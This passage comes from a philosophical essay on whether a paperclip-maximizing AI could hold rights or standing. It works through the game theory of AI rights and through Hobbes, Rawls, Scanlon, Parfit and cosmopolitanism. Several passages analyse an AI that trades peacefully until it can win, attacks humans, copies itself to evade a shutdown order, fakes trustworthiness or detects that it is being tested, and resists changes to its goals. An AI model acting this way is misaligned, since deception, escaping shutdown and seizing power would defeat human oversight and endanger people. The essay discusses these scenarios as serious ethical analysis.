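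Salib and Goldstein first test a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AI work for them almost all the time, but it would get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and humans would get 3,500. The apparent stability of this arrangement depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with no more than 2,999, and they would do better to leave the AI alone. But an AI that humans left alone would do better to attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect a right that required them to give up so much.

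Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, which corporations already have. A court couldn't enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the court might not survive a breach. But it could enforce a contract to supply a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

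In the revised game, each completed trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then best for both, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a party that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

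Their argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. They would withhold some rights that people take for granted, so an AI would have no right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its affairs entirely private. They make no strong prediction about whether it should vote. They think overriding the rights an AI did have would matter less morally than overriding human rights, because the AI's rights exist to protect humans. A maximizer could therefore own a great deal under their scheme without having standing, since nobody would consider its interests for its own sake.

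One worry about such proposals is that legal rights could prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights regularly conflict and courts already know how to balance them. It argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights as if they were mere objects. The reply is persuasive about the law, since people with rights can still go to prison after a fair trial. But a trial takes time, and a maximizer that expected a shutdown order could use the delay to copy itself.

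Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a different danger, that a moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack once humans have no chance of winning. They would make its rights conditional on legal duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest that humans could build a system that would cripple advanced AI chip production if an AI took over. Nash's solution shows why such a system might help. In the third row of the table, humans get only 0.0015. If they could ensure that a war would destroy 30% of the resources, their share would rise to about 0.15, even though their chance of winning would still be one in a thousand.

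### Would it keep its side of the bargain?

A desire for more doesn't by itself make an agent break its promises. Many companies want unlimited profits and still pay their suppliers, because they would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Hobbes gave a similar answer to a character he called the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when he could gain by breaking it. Hobbes replied that a known cheat can't expect others to accept him into a group for protection. This reply works as long as the cheat needs the group, but a sufficiently powerful machine might not need it.

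This is also a weakness in Salib and Goldstein's model. They assume that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it would lose everything it had earned from trade. A maximizer would presumably keep those earnings. After 1,667 peaceful trades it would have about 5,000 and could attack to gain another 5,000. However long it had cooperated, it would hold back only if it expected future trade to be worth more than that.

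Future trade might not be worth enough to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and suggest that it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 would add up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. A paperclip maximizer would value a paperclip made in a thousand years as much as one made today, but it would still have to allow for the chance that trade might stop. A 0.1% chance of that after each trade has the same effect as the discount. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger trades would make peace more attractive, but the result is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest.

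Their argument also requires humans to remain useful. They point out that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Likewise, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes. It could keep hiring them even if it were better than humans at everything.

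The arrangement depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI that lacked chips could offer them food or energy in exchange for their work. If it lacked energy, though, it would do better to take over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". This is a more serious problem for the paperclip maximizer than for the AI that looks for primes, because making paperclips takes matter and energy, which humans also need to live. The maximizer would gain from a bargain only if each worker saved it more resources than it could get from the worker's food, land and body.

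According to *Against Coercion* (2026), a superintelligence might also stay loyal after receiving rights because the same contract would protect it from other AIs. If several AIs of similar strength had different goals, each might want to preserve a legal system that restrained the rest. This would be close to Hobbes's original situation, with humans protected by an agreement among stronger parties. But such an agreement wouldn't restrain a single dominant maximizer. It also wouldn't help if the other AIs were copies of that maximizer, since, as Salib and Goldstein note, copies that share a goal and can coordinate would in effect act as one agent.

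Gauthier's answer to the Fool doesn't require endless trade. He argues that it can be rational to become the kind of agent that keeps fair agreements, even when breaking one would pay, because others will make agreements only with agents they trust. This depends on how well they can tell who is trustworthy. Suppose humans and a maximizer play the original game with payoffs of 3,000, 5,000, 1,000 and 0, and that both attack if humans don't trust the machine. Let r be the chance that humans recognize a trustworthy machine, and f the chance that an untrustworthy one fools them. Becoming trustworthy is better for the maximizer if

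3,000r + 1,000(1 − r) > 5,000f + 1,000(1 − f)

which simplifies to r > 2f. A trustworthy machine must be more than twice as likely to earn trust as an untrustworthy one. A human negotiator might meet this condition if deception is difficult and friends can vouch for them. A very capable machine might be much better at deception, so merely promising to keep its agreements would prove little.

On the other hand, people may be able to inspect a machine's internal workings in ways they can't inspect a human mind. A maximizer could then make its promises credible in the way Bostrom described, by altering its own goals so that it never broke an agreement. If humans could verify the change and the machine couldn't later undo it, its partners would no longer have to rely on its calculations about future trade. The machine would still have to decide whether to trust the humans, whose next government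 could repeal its rights.

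## Could it demand that our principles be justifiable to it?

A bargain protects a party only while that party can offer or threaten something. Contractualists in Kant's tradition start from respect instead. They think we owe each person principles that we can justify to them, even if they couldn't harm us for failing to do so. This view protects infants and the very poor much better than Hobbes's covenant does. It might also better protect a weak maximizer, if a maximizer is the kind of thing to which anyone owes a justification.

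### Choosing principles without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls works out what fairness requires by imagining people who must agree on the basic rules of the society they will share. They choose from what he calls the original position, behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they don't know their personal characteristics, their social circumstances or their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worthwhile. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences. Someone who doesn't know her own religion won't propose putting one church in charge of the schools, because she may turn out to belong to another. Rawls argues that the parties would first choose equal basic liberties. They would then allow inequalities of wealth and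 office only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off gained from the arrangement.

The veil of ignorance makes the choice of rules fair among those it covers, but it can't determine whom it should cover. If you might turn out to be a paperclip maximizer, you would want rules that let maximizers own steel, just as you would want rules against killing cows for beef if you might turn out to be a cow. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has the same limit, because it can't determine whose volition should be extrapolated.

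John Harsanyi's version of the veil shows how much depends on this. In the 1950s he asked what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. If there are n people, her expected utility from a policy x is

(u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

This is the average utility. With a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi's veil gives the same result as preference utilitarianism and also needs a common scale. Suppose that "anyone" includes one maximizer and ten billion humans. The chooser then has about one chance in ten billion of being the machine, which rarely affects her decision. She will still give the machine whatever humans have no use for, since she loses nothing by this if she turns out to be human. If the machine has already copied itself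 a trillion times, she will almost certainly turn out to be one of the copies.

It's hard to say how a chooser should treat the chance of being the *unconscious* maximizer. She can ignore it if she cares only about how her life will feel, since being the maximizer wouldn't feel like anything, but not if she cares whether her preferences will be satisfied.

Rawls doesn't let the parties estimate their chances of being anyone in particular, and they compare primary goods rather than satisfactions. These goods include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect. His theory bases them on what people need as citizens, not on how strongly they desire things. A citizen who wants far more than others has no larger claim, and has to adjust her plans to what she can fairly expect. If the machine were a citizen on these terms, it would start with the same claim as a woman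 who wants a small garden, and it could spend its income on paperclips. It would not be entitled to its neighbours' surplus just because they had no use for it. But equal shares would give it as much reason to copy itself as equal votes would, so Rawls's theory would also need some rule about copies.

### Those who can give justice

Rawls says who belongs behind the veil in the section "The Basis of Equality". The parties represent moral persons, who are capable of having a conception of the good and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. He sums this up: "Those who can give justice are owed justice."

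Rawls treats being a moral person as a range property, which means that everyone above a minimum has it equally, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close to the edge. A saint and a moderately decent shopkeeper therefore have equal standing, even though the saint is more just. Their equality also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their plans for life, so the fact that paperclips are worthless is no reason to exclude the machine.

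The maximizer has something like a conception of the good, since it pursues one end for its own sake and organizes everything it does around it. But Rawls describes the capacity as one for forming, *revising* and rationally pursuing such a conception, and the maximizer never revises its final goal. This may not matter much, because a monk who never doubts his vocation still has the capacity to reconsider it, and the maximizer might be able to rewrite its goal if it had a reason to. But a doubt about God could give the monk a reason, whereas the maximizer would change its goal only to get more paperclips. It therefore passes this part of the test only if we read the requirement generously.

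The paperclip maximizer does worse on the sense of justice. It can learn fair principles and apply them to difficult cases, perhaps better than any judge. But Rawls also requires a desire to act *from* the principles, and an agent whose only final goal is paperclips can't want fair terms for their own sake. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls describes merely rational agents, who pursue their ends efficiently but don't recognize that other people's claims have any force of their own. The law-abiding maximizer and the killing maximizer are both agents of this kind, and they differ only in which behavior produces more paperclips in their circumstances.

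A few humans may be merely rational too. Rawls thought only scattered individuals lacked the capacity for justice, and he tried to interpret the requirement generously. A capacity counts even if it hasn't developed, so infants qualify. He would also assure equal justice to anyone who could have taken part in the initial agreement "were it not for fortuitous circumstances".

This generosity is hard to confine to humans. The maximizer's makers could presumably have given it a sense of justice, and an engineer might still be able to add one, whereas doctors cannot do the same for some adults who have never cared about fairness. An infant grows into its sense of justice, while the machine would resist the engineer and might become a different agent if changed. That is a good reason to distinguish the machine from an infant, but not from an adult who would resist treatment just as firmly.

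Rawls concedes that people permanently without moral personality "may present a difficulty", but he assumes that this wouldn't materially affect his account. Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, among others, have found this unsatisfactory. Rawls never says that a sense of justice is *necessary* for someone to have a claim to justice, only that we don't seem to owe strict justice to creatures without one, though we do owe animals compassion and humanity. A Rawlsian could therefore include humans who lack the capacity for a sense of justice on some further ground. But Rawls doesn't supply that ground, and anyone who did would have to explain why the machine should be left out.

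### Could a machine have a sense of justice?

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply Rawls's test to AI systems. They argue that a system with no experiences could have both capacities, and would then be a person with valid claims on the rest of society. They don't think any present system qualifies, or that future ones will unless somebody deliberately builds them to.

Rawls required citizens to have a sense of justice because he worried that a society of people who keep the rules only while it suits them would fall apart when the balance of power shifted. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that the trouble with such people is their unreliability, not a lack of warm feeling. On this reading, an agent has a sense of justice if it stays disposed to act on fair principles across a wide range of circumstances, including when it would gain by breaking them. Engineers could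 test for this by checking whether a system behaves the same way in simulations where it belongs to a majority and in simulations where it belongs to a minority.

The law-abiding maximizer would fail an honest version of the test. Offered some unguarded steel and no prospect of punishment, it would take the steel. (It would also have every reason to work out that it was being tested, a complication that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention and set aside.)

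Suppose a machine altered its own goals so that it never broke an agreement, and it now keeps fair terms even when this means making fewer paperclips. It made the change to attract trading partners, but many people first learned to share because their parents wanted them to stop fighting, and nobody thinks their sense of justice is fake for that reason. If the machine's new disposition is stable and extends beyond contracts to fair treatment generally, it's hard to see what else Rawls could require. The machine is no longer strictly a paperclip maximizer, because some of its choices now depend on something other than the number of paperclips. Rawls's theory can thus include an agent whose whole idea of a good life is paperclips, provided that it pursues them on fair terms.

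Howells-Whitaker and Lazar may be too generous about how a machine could meet the condition. They allow that its commitment might consist partly of software that intercepts forbidden actions, but the disposition has to belong to the agent itself. A burglar constantly guarded by a policeman reliably refrains from burglary, but that doesn't give him a sense of justice.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against adding sentience to Rawls's requirements, which would exclude unconscious machines. In one of their cases, machines with no experiences have worked alongside humans, kept to the principles of justice and helped produce a surplus. When it is time to divide the surplus, the humans say the machines get nothing because they don't really understand justice without feeling anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that the lack of sentience made no difference to the work or the cooperation.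 In another case, an upgrade gives such a machine the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If sentience were the missing condition, this upgrade would be enough to raise the machine from the status of a chair to that of a citizen.

The shrimp case is less decisive than it looks, because any threshold lets a tiny change have a large effect. A slight improvement in a being's sense of justice could also carry it over Rawls's minimum. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls's minimum marks the ability to take part in fair cooperation, and that sentience contributes nothing to that ability. This will persuade people who think the ability to cooperate is enough for equal standing. People who think equal standing also requires experiencing one's life as going well or badly will want both conditions. The dispute makes little difference for the paperclip maximizer, because it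 lacks a sense of justice whether or not it is conscious. A conscious one might still have the weaker standing that Rawls gives to animals.

Being a person in this sense wouldn't entitle a machine to exactly the same treatment as humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" has no clear meaning for something that can split and merge at will. Rawls assumed that people are similar enough in power that nobody can dominate the rest, which is part of why they need to cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in the city. Even in a theory built on respect, a machine that needed nobody might have little reason to enter the agreement.

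### Unreasonable people

Most of the humans who worry defenders of inclusion are capable of justice but hold views that conflict with it, such as that the state should force everybody into the true faith. *Political Liberalism* deals with these people separately. Rawls expects free people to disagree permanently about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He calls a doctrine reasonable if, among other things, it doesn't reject the essentials of a democratic regime. A society owes its citizens a constitution that all reasonable people could accept, but it must contain unreasonable doctrines, as it contains war and disease, so that they don't destroy its just institutions.

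Under Rawls's standard, neither a zealot who would impose his faith on everyone nor a maximizer that would turn everyone's land into factories can veto a constitution because it frustrates their plans. If the programmers adopted this standard, they would have no duty to make the future acceptable to either. The standard excludes the demands of the maximizer and of a great many people whom the inclusion argument was supposed to cover.

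On the usual reading, though, containment applies to the doctrine and doesn't strip the zealot of his rights. He keeps his property, his vote and his right to a fair trial unless he becomes a serious threat. He keeps them because he has the capacity for justice, even if he isn't exercising it. That reason doesn't apply to the maximizer, so Rawls does distinguish it from the ordinary zealot.

The line is harder to defend for zealots whose values would survive idealization. An undeveloped sense of justice presumably develops through reflection and better information. If a man would still be unmoved by other people's claims after learning everything relevant and thinking about it for as long as he liked, it is doubtful that he ever had the capacity for a sense of justice. Many people with unusual values could reflect fully, keep those values and still want to live by fair terms. Those who wouldn't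 want to are in much the same position as the machine.

### Reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon's theory does not use a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* notes that "contractualism" in its narrow sense refers to his view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is disallowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we consider what living under it would be like from each person's position, find the most serious objection, and compare it with the most serious objection to the alternatives. A pedestrian could reasonably reject a rule that let drivers ignore red lights, because her risk of death is a stronger objection than a driver's delay.

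Scanlon thinks that we owe justification to beings who can hold attitudes for reasons. A woman who believes a bridge is safe will normally stop believing it when she sees a large crack. Intentions and fears can respond to reasons too, but hunger doesn't, since you can be hungry while knowing you have no reason to eat. The maximizer's desire for paperclips is more like hunger, because no argument would remove it. But its beliefs and intentions do respond to reasons. For example, it would cancel a mine if it learned that the ore was poor. So we seem to owe it justification, although Scanlon appears to have had conscious beings in mind, and his theory may not extend to an unconscious maximizer.

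The maximizer's indifference to fairness doesn't disqualify it either. Scanlon is more inclusive than Rawls on this point, because his formula depends on what people could reasonably reject *if* they were looking for principles that others could accept too. A swindler has no interest in finding such principles, but we still owe him a justification for his prison sentence.

Even if we owe an AI system a justification for our principles, it can reject them only for the kinds of reasons that Scanlon allows anyone to give. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which uses his theory to guide the decisions of robots and chatbots, a reason for rejecting a principle must be personal, individual and generic. A personal reason concerns what the principle does to someone, not how good or bad it makes the world. An individual reason is one person's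 own, so people can't add their complaints together. A generic reason is one that anybody in the same position would have.

"There would be fewer paperclips" is clearly an impersonal complaint, so it isn't grounds for rejecting a principle. "You destroyed me" sounds personal. It may count even if the maximizer wouldn't mind being destroyed for the sake of more paperclips, because generic reasons don't depend on each individual's attitudes. A man too depressed to care whether he lives still has a complaint against his murderer. If the maximizer is conscious, destroying it may likewise deprive it of something, whether or not it cares. It's much harder to say what an unconscious maximizer would lose apart from paperclips.

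"You blocked my life's project" is the complaint most worth debating. Scanlon accepts that some personal reasons have nothing to do with wellbeing, and nearly everyone could object to a rule that let others wreck their life's work for no good reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that we understand little about what an artificial person could reasonably reject. We know exactly what a paperclip maximizer would object to, but we don't know whether its objection is about the machine itself or about the paperclips.

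A human can also devote her life to an impersonal cause. Ruth, for example, has spent forty years protecting a rare frog that lives in one marsh, which the government now plans to drain. Her complaint that the frogs will die out is impersonal, but her complaint that the government is destroying her life's work seems personal. If the government offered to save two other equally rare species of frog in exchange for the marsh, Ruth might accept for the sake of the frogs, but she would still lose the place she knew and the work that structured her days. A maximizer that received a similar offer in paperclips would lose nothing it cared about, which suggests that its complaint was impersonal all along.

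But this reasoning can't be quite right, because it implies that Ruth's complaint would shrink as her devotion became purer. Suppose she had never cared who saved the frogs, or which frogs they were, and would have been equally happy to spend the forty years licking envelopes if that had saved more of them. Her complaint would then be weaker than that of a vain conservationist who wanted a reserve named after him.

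A follower of Scanlon might answer that Ruth has a personal reason to want a life in which she can respond to things of value, and that frogs are valuable while paperclips aren't. This answer supports Ruth's complaint, but not the complaint of a person whose life's work is as pointless as the machine's. It also makes the strength of someone's complaint depend on whether others approve of their cause.

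Ruth may have another complaint that the machine lacks. If the government never consulted her, it treated her as someone who didn't count. People generally have reason to object to that, and the objection is personal even when the decision concerns a marsh or a galaxy they will never visit. This might justify giving divergent humans a say about distant places without letting anyone complain about the places themselves. The maximizer minds an insult only as a sign that it will get less steel. Still, it would be strange to conclude that we may ignore those who don't mind being ignored, since some very humble people don't mind.

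### Parfit's objections

The ban on adding complaints together can work for or against the machine. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and saving him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football match that many people are watching. Because no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as Jones's, we must rescue him, however large the audience. For the same reason, the complaints of a million sadists couldn't outweigh their victim's, and a trillion copies of a maximizer would have no stronger objection than a single copy would.

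But the ban also stops humans from combining their objections to a single machine. Suppose the maximizer wants a small iron asteroid that would otherwise provide every human with a spoon. If its complaint about its life's project is personal, that complaint easily outweighs any one person's loss of a spoon, and the ban prevents ten billion such losses from being added together.

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit argues that Scanlon should give up the ban. In one of his cases, Jack and a million others will all die at 30. Doctors can let Jack live to 70, or they can let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. On the simplest form of Scanlon's view, they should give Jack the forty extra years, because nobody else stands to lose as much. Parfit thinks this is clearly false. He would let the others appeal to their combined benefit, at least when they are as badly off as Jack and the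 benefit to each is significant. If he's right, humans could sometimes combine their claims against a maximizer's, though probably not over something as minor as spoons. The maximizer's copies could combine their claims too, if each stood to lose something significant and personal.

Parfit also wants Scanlon to drop the limit to personal reasons, and in *Responses* (2017) he again says that Scanlon should give up two of his claims about the grounds for rejecting a principle. His main example is a choice between two energy policies. The first is slightly better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. It also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive by then would never have existed under the second policy. Their lives are worth living, so the first policy hasn't made them worse off. The better-off people who might have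 lived instead never exist, so they can't complain. If only personal reasons count, it seems nobody can reject a principle that permits the first policy. Parfit concludes that we must be able to object that the policy makes things go much worse.

Scanlon agrees that outcomes can be impersonally bad, and gives animal pain as an example. But he says his theory is about what we owe to *each other*, which by definition excludes impersonal reasons. Parfit replies that this definition can't settle which acts are wrong in the other senses people care about, such as being blameworthy or giving us reason for remorse.

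The future of the galaxies has the same structure as the energy case. If the programmers give every distant galaxy to a maximizer, the people who would have lived there will never exist, but those alive now can still live comfortably. People alive now seem to have no personal reason to reject a principle that permits the gift, except that nobody consulted them. The maximizer also has no personal reason to reject a principle that forbids the gift, if its only objection is that there would be fewer paperclips.

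With Parfit's revision, people could object that a universe of paperclips would be a terrible waste. The maximizer couldn't object in the same way to a universe without them, because Parfit means reasons everyone has to want things to go better, and the maximizer has never claimed that paperclips make anything better. Dropping the limit therefore strengthens the case against the maximizer, though it might have seemed to let in the maximizer's complaint about paperclips. The revision would be just as unhelpful to a human who wanted to fill the galaxies with something worthless. It is also available only to those who believe, as Parfit did, that some outcomes really are better than others. Anyone who thinks "waste" just expresses what humans happen to want must admit that the maximizer can express what it wants too.

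## Do cosmopolitan values and liberal tolerance extend to it?

Many people who would regard a universe of paperclips as a waste deny that they are favouring their own species. They call themselves cosmopolitans and would be delighted by galaxies full of creatures nothing like us. In an older sense, a cosmopolitan is someone who respects strangers whatever they do with their lives. The two outlooks usually go together, but they differ over a paperclip maximizer, because respecting it doesn't require valuing what it makes.

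### Respecting strangers and valuing strange lives

Diogenes, a Greek Cynic of the fourth century BC, was the first philosopher to call himself a citizen of the world. In *The Case for Contamination*, Kwame Anthony Appiah borrows the idea for an ethics that starts from individuals rather than nations, tribes or "peoples". In passages that Stanford CIS (2006) reproduced, he adds that there are many values worth living by and nobody can live by all of them. Cosmopolitans should therefore expect other people to live differently, and should respect their freedom to choose.

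Immanuel Kant gave strangers a more definite right, which he called hospitality. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that nobody may treat a peaceful foreigner as an enemy merely for arriving. The foreigner can visit and offer to trade, but he can't demand to stay, and his hosts may send him away if doing so won't destroy him.

Both philosophers were writing about humans. Appiah's book *Cosmopolitanism* describes the people we can now reach as our "conspecifics", members of the same species. His pluralism would give little support for including the machine anyway, because it accepts many values but not all, and making paperclips is unlikely to be one of them. Respect for choice offers a stronger argument, since people are free to choose badly, but that argument depends on whether a maximizer is autonomous, which is disputed.

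Kant's right is easier to extend because it depends on how the visitor behaves, not on what he wants. Kant thought that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were intelligent, because good laws would keep their selfishness in check. A law-abiding maximizer is like one of these devils. Hospitality would give it little, though. People couldn't destroy it for coming to them with an offer to buy steel, but they could turn it away. Kant also held that originally nobody had more right than anyone else to any particular place on Earth. If the same is true of distant galaxies, neither humans nor the machine has a prior claim to them.

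Writers on AI generally mean something else by "cosmopolitan." In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky observes that people have repeatedly found a foreign way of life repugnant or confusing, then later discovered that it contained good things they hadn't understood. A cosmopolitan learns from this and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives. An alien civilization might look barren to us but turn out, once we understood it, to be worth as much as our own. Yudkowsky would happily see the galaxies go to non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways we couldn't understand. But he thinks anyone who really understood a paperclip maximizer's universe would be horrified.

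Nate Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, distinguishes his taste for vanilla ice cream from his wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy, and that alien minds feel alien satisfaction when their desires come true. He doesn't need the future to contain vanilla, but he wants somebody to be there to enjoy whatever it does contain. He compares this to the difference between an empty gallery and one with a visitor who appreciates the art. He stresses that this generous wish is still a human one. We may be fond of an alien ant-queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but our fondness won't make her care about us.

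Yudkowsky says that he and the people who would let AIs go their own way disagree only about facts, namely what a paperclip maximizer would do with the galaxies. That is true of people who expect it to build a wonderful civilization, but not of someone who agrees that the result would be worthless and still asks whether the machine has a claim to some of the steel. That person is asking who has standing, which isn't settled by showing that a future of paperclips would be bad.

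Soares's stated view may even imply that the machine's success has some value. He wants us to care about sentient beings everywhere, however alien, and about their achieving their "weird alien desires". A conscious maximizer that delights in paperclips has such a desire, so by this standard its satisfaction is good even if the paperclips are worthless in themselves. But one machine's enjoyment doesn't need very much space. Carlsmith cites an estimate of roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies, and filling them all for one contented machine would leave no room for a vast number of other possible beings. If the maximizer were unconscious, no one would enjoy the paperclips.

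An exchange beneath Soares's essay shows how valuing other beings can differ from respecting them. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued that humans care at least a little about what weaker agents actually want. People who are kind to cows, he said, want the cows to get what the cows want, and wouldn't settle for a world full of attractive cow-shaped objects. Soares doubted that he was kind in quite this way. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. Christiano replied that if creatures really disliked the way we proposed to help them, most people would try a different way.

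If someone gave a paperclip maximizer Soares's kind of help by rewiring it to enjoy friendship, the new machine might have a delightful life, but the old one would have resisted to the end because the change would mean fewer paperclips. Christiano's kind of respect would let it keep making paperclips with very few resources. Carlsmith sides with Christiano here, and says in a note that we shouldn't teach aliens the value of friendship.

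Without this respect, cosmopolitan values aren't entirely safe for humans either. Another commenter on the same essay expected that, after reflection, they would give beings alive in 2022 no special consideration over possible beings who seemed cooler. A reader of a longer essay by Soares, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, asked why we should want to share the universe with ant-people who would murder us if they could. The reader argued that if we controlled all of it, we could choose the best proportions of human-descended and alien minds ourselves. This reasoning values existing beings for what they add to the mix, so it might exclude many humans too. The inclusion argument therefore needs the older cosmopolitanism of Appiah and Kant as well as a love of variety.

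### The neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith tests how far such respect goes with his kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips. He imagines them as a sect that arose in the 1960s in a liberal society like our own. Neat stacks of boxes fill their backyards and sometimes their living rooms, and the richer members own warehouses. On the same street, Alicia listens to noise music, Jim watches trashy television while drunk, and Jason is a Mormon. Liberals don't think the neighbours should stop Alicia, Jim or Jason, and Carlsmith doesn't see why paperclips should be different.

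His explanation relies on the boundaries that liberal societies draw between spheres belonging to different people, such as their bodies, homes and property. Some preferences are about maintaining these boundaries, such as the wish that nobody should steal. Others, which he calls meddling preferences, are about what other people do inside their own spheres. For example, a man may believe, perhaps rightly, that a garage full of paperclips would make a better music studio, even though the garage belongs to his neighbour.

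Theories that rank whole worlds from better to worse tend to ignore such lines, because a garage is part of the world too. In principle, a classical utilitarian would want to replace Jim's evening with a more pleasant one. With enough power, she would also have reason to replace Jim, since his atoms could produce pleasure more efficiently in another form. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortably similar to what the killing maximizer does.

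In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Roger Dearnaley objected that utilitarians can be liberals too. People want to do as they like at home, so letting them do it usually increases total utility. That may well be true, but the neighbours' preferences about what other people do at home count towards the same total. If enough neighbours hated the sight of paperclips, someone who kept boxes of them in his garage would have to get rid of them. On Carlsmith's account, the garage still belongs to its owner however many people object.

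Carlsmith then imagines that the sect prospers. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and they make the whole society richer and healthier. Every sale they make is voluntary and fully informed. Within a few decades they will have more power than all the other groups combined, and great influence over humanity's long-term future, but Carlsmith asks us to suppose that they will still respect the law. Nobody dies, the piles of paperclips contain no hidden suffering, and everyone else keeps a backyard that is enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

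The story leaves out killing and theft, so only the worry about worthless goals remains. Carlsmith still thinks so many paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he considers this a very different sort of disaster from a massacre, one that doesn't justify the same response.

In his example about self-defence, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to. But you may not run over five people in the road, even if you are dying and that is the only way to reach the hospital. A maximizer that kills people is like the intruders. A law-abiding one that is buying up galaxies is more like the people in the road, since it is in the way of a better future but isn't attacking anyone.

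People may still compete with the sect. Carlsmith compares the contest over the galaxies to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory, and contrasts this with a country defending itself against invasion. People who prefer joy and beauty could outbid the sect, found their own colonies or try to win over its children, but they would be the aggressors if they seized its warehouses.

This may seem too permissive. Q Home, another commenter, asked how consensual the trades could be if everyone could foresee the outcome and other groups didn't agree to it. The objection is reasonable, because someone who sells the sect a field agrees to lose the field, not to a future of paperclips, and can't prevent that future by refusing to sell. But liberal societies already limit monopolies without condemning what the monopolist makes. A law that no group could own more than a tenth of the galaxies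 would restrain the sect and a group that wanted to fill them with poetry equally. The same law could apply to a law-abiding maximizer, if its copies counted as one group, and would still leave the maximizer about two billion galaxies.

Tolerance offers less when nobody owns anything yet, because boundaries protect what someone already holds. Carlsmith admits that it's hard to say when something becomes someone's. Programmers who respected boundaries would have to leave the maximizer's warehouse alone, but tolerance alone wouldn't give the maximizer, or a human with divergent values, a say over unclaimed galaxies. For that, Carlsmith relies on his separate argument that the reasons for giving all humans influence also apply to some AIs.

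The sect is also easier to like than the machine. The commenter oligo pictured human enthusiasts with favourite brands, rival factions, heroes and friends, and expected their descendants to move on to other interests eventually. The maximizer has no such culture or friendships around its paperclips and would never stop pursuing them. This difference probably explains much of readers' sympathy for the sect. But if humans learned to fix their descendants' values permanently, a human sect could stay devoted to paperclips for just as long.

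### Where tolerance stops

Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he wrote partly to illustrate points in metaethics, contains a much harder case. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human spaceship meets a crystalline species that greets it with a huge archive of its texts and images. The aliens have science, fiction, honour and friendship, and no longer fight wars among themselves, but they eat their children. A parent may produce a hundred, of whom only one can survive. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest and scream while the adults eat them.

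The ship's psychologist traces the practice to the aliens' ancestors, who penned their young together and couldn't feed them all. More survived when the tribe killed some, so adults punished any parent who hid a child or favored their own. The aliens' other moral feelings grew out of the emotions that supported this practice, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children." They could now alter themselves to have only one child each, but they choose not to because they regard the killing as a holy sacrifice.

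The science-fiction writer Peter Watts remarked in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew finds it surprisingly hard to explain why the Babyeaters' custom of eating their children is wrong. Appiah's version of cosmopolitanism suggests that the custom is wrong, even if it is sacred to the Babyeaters as a people, because moral concern starts with individuals and the children are individuals who don't want to die.

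Carlsmith draws the limit of tolerance in much the same place. Parents may run their household in many ways, but they may not torture their child, even in private. Outsiders can sometimes cross a boundary to stop a grave violation of someone else's boundaries inside it. This permission is much narrower than permission to cross whenever somebody is wasting resources.

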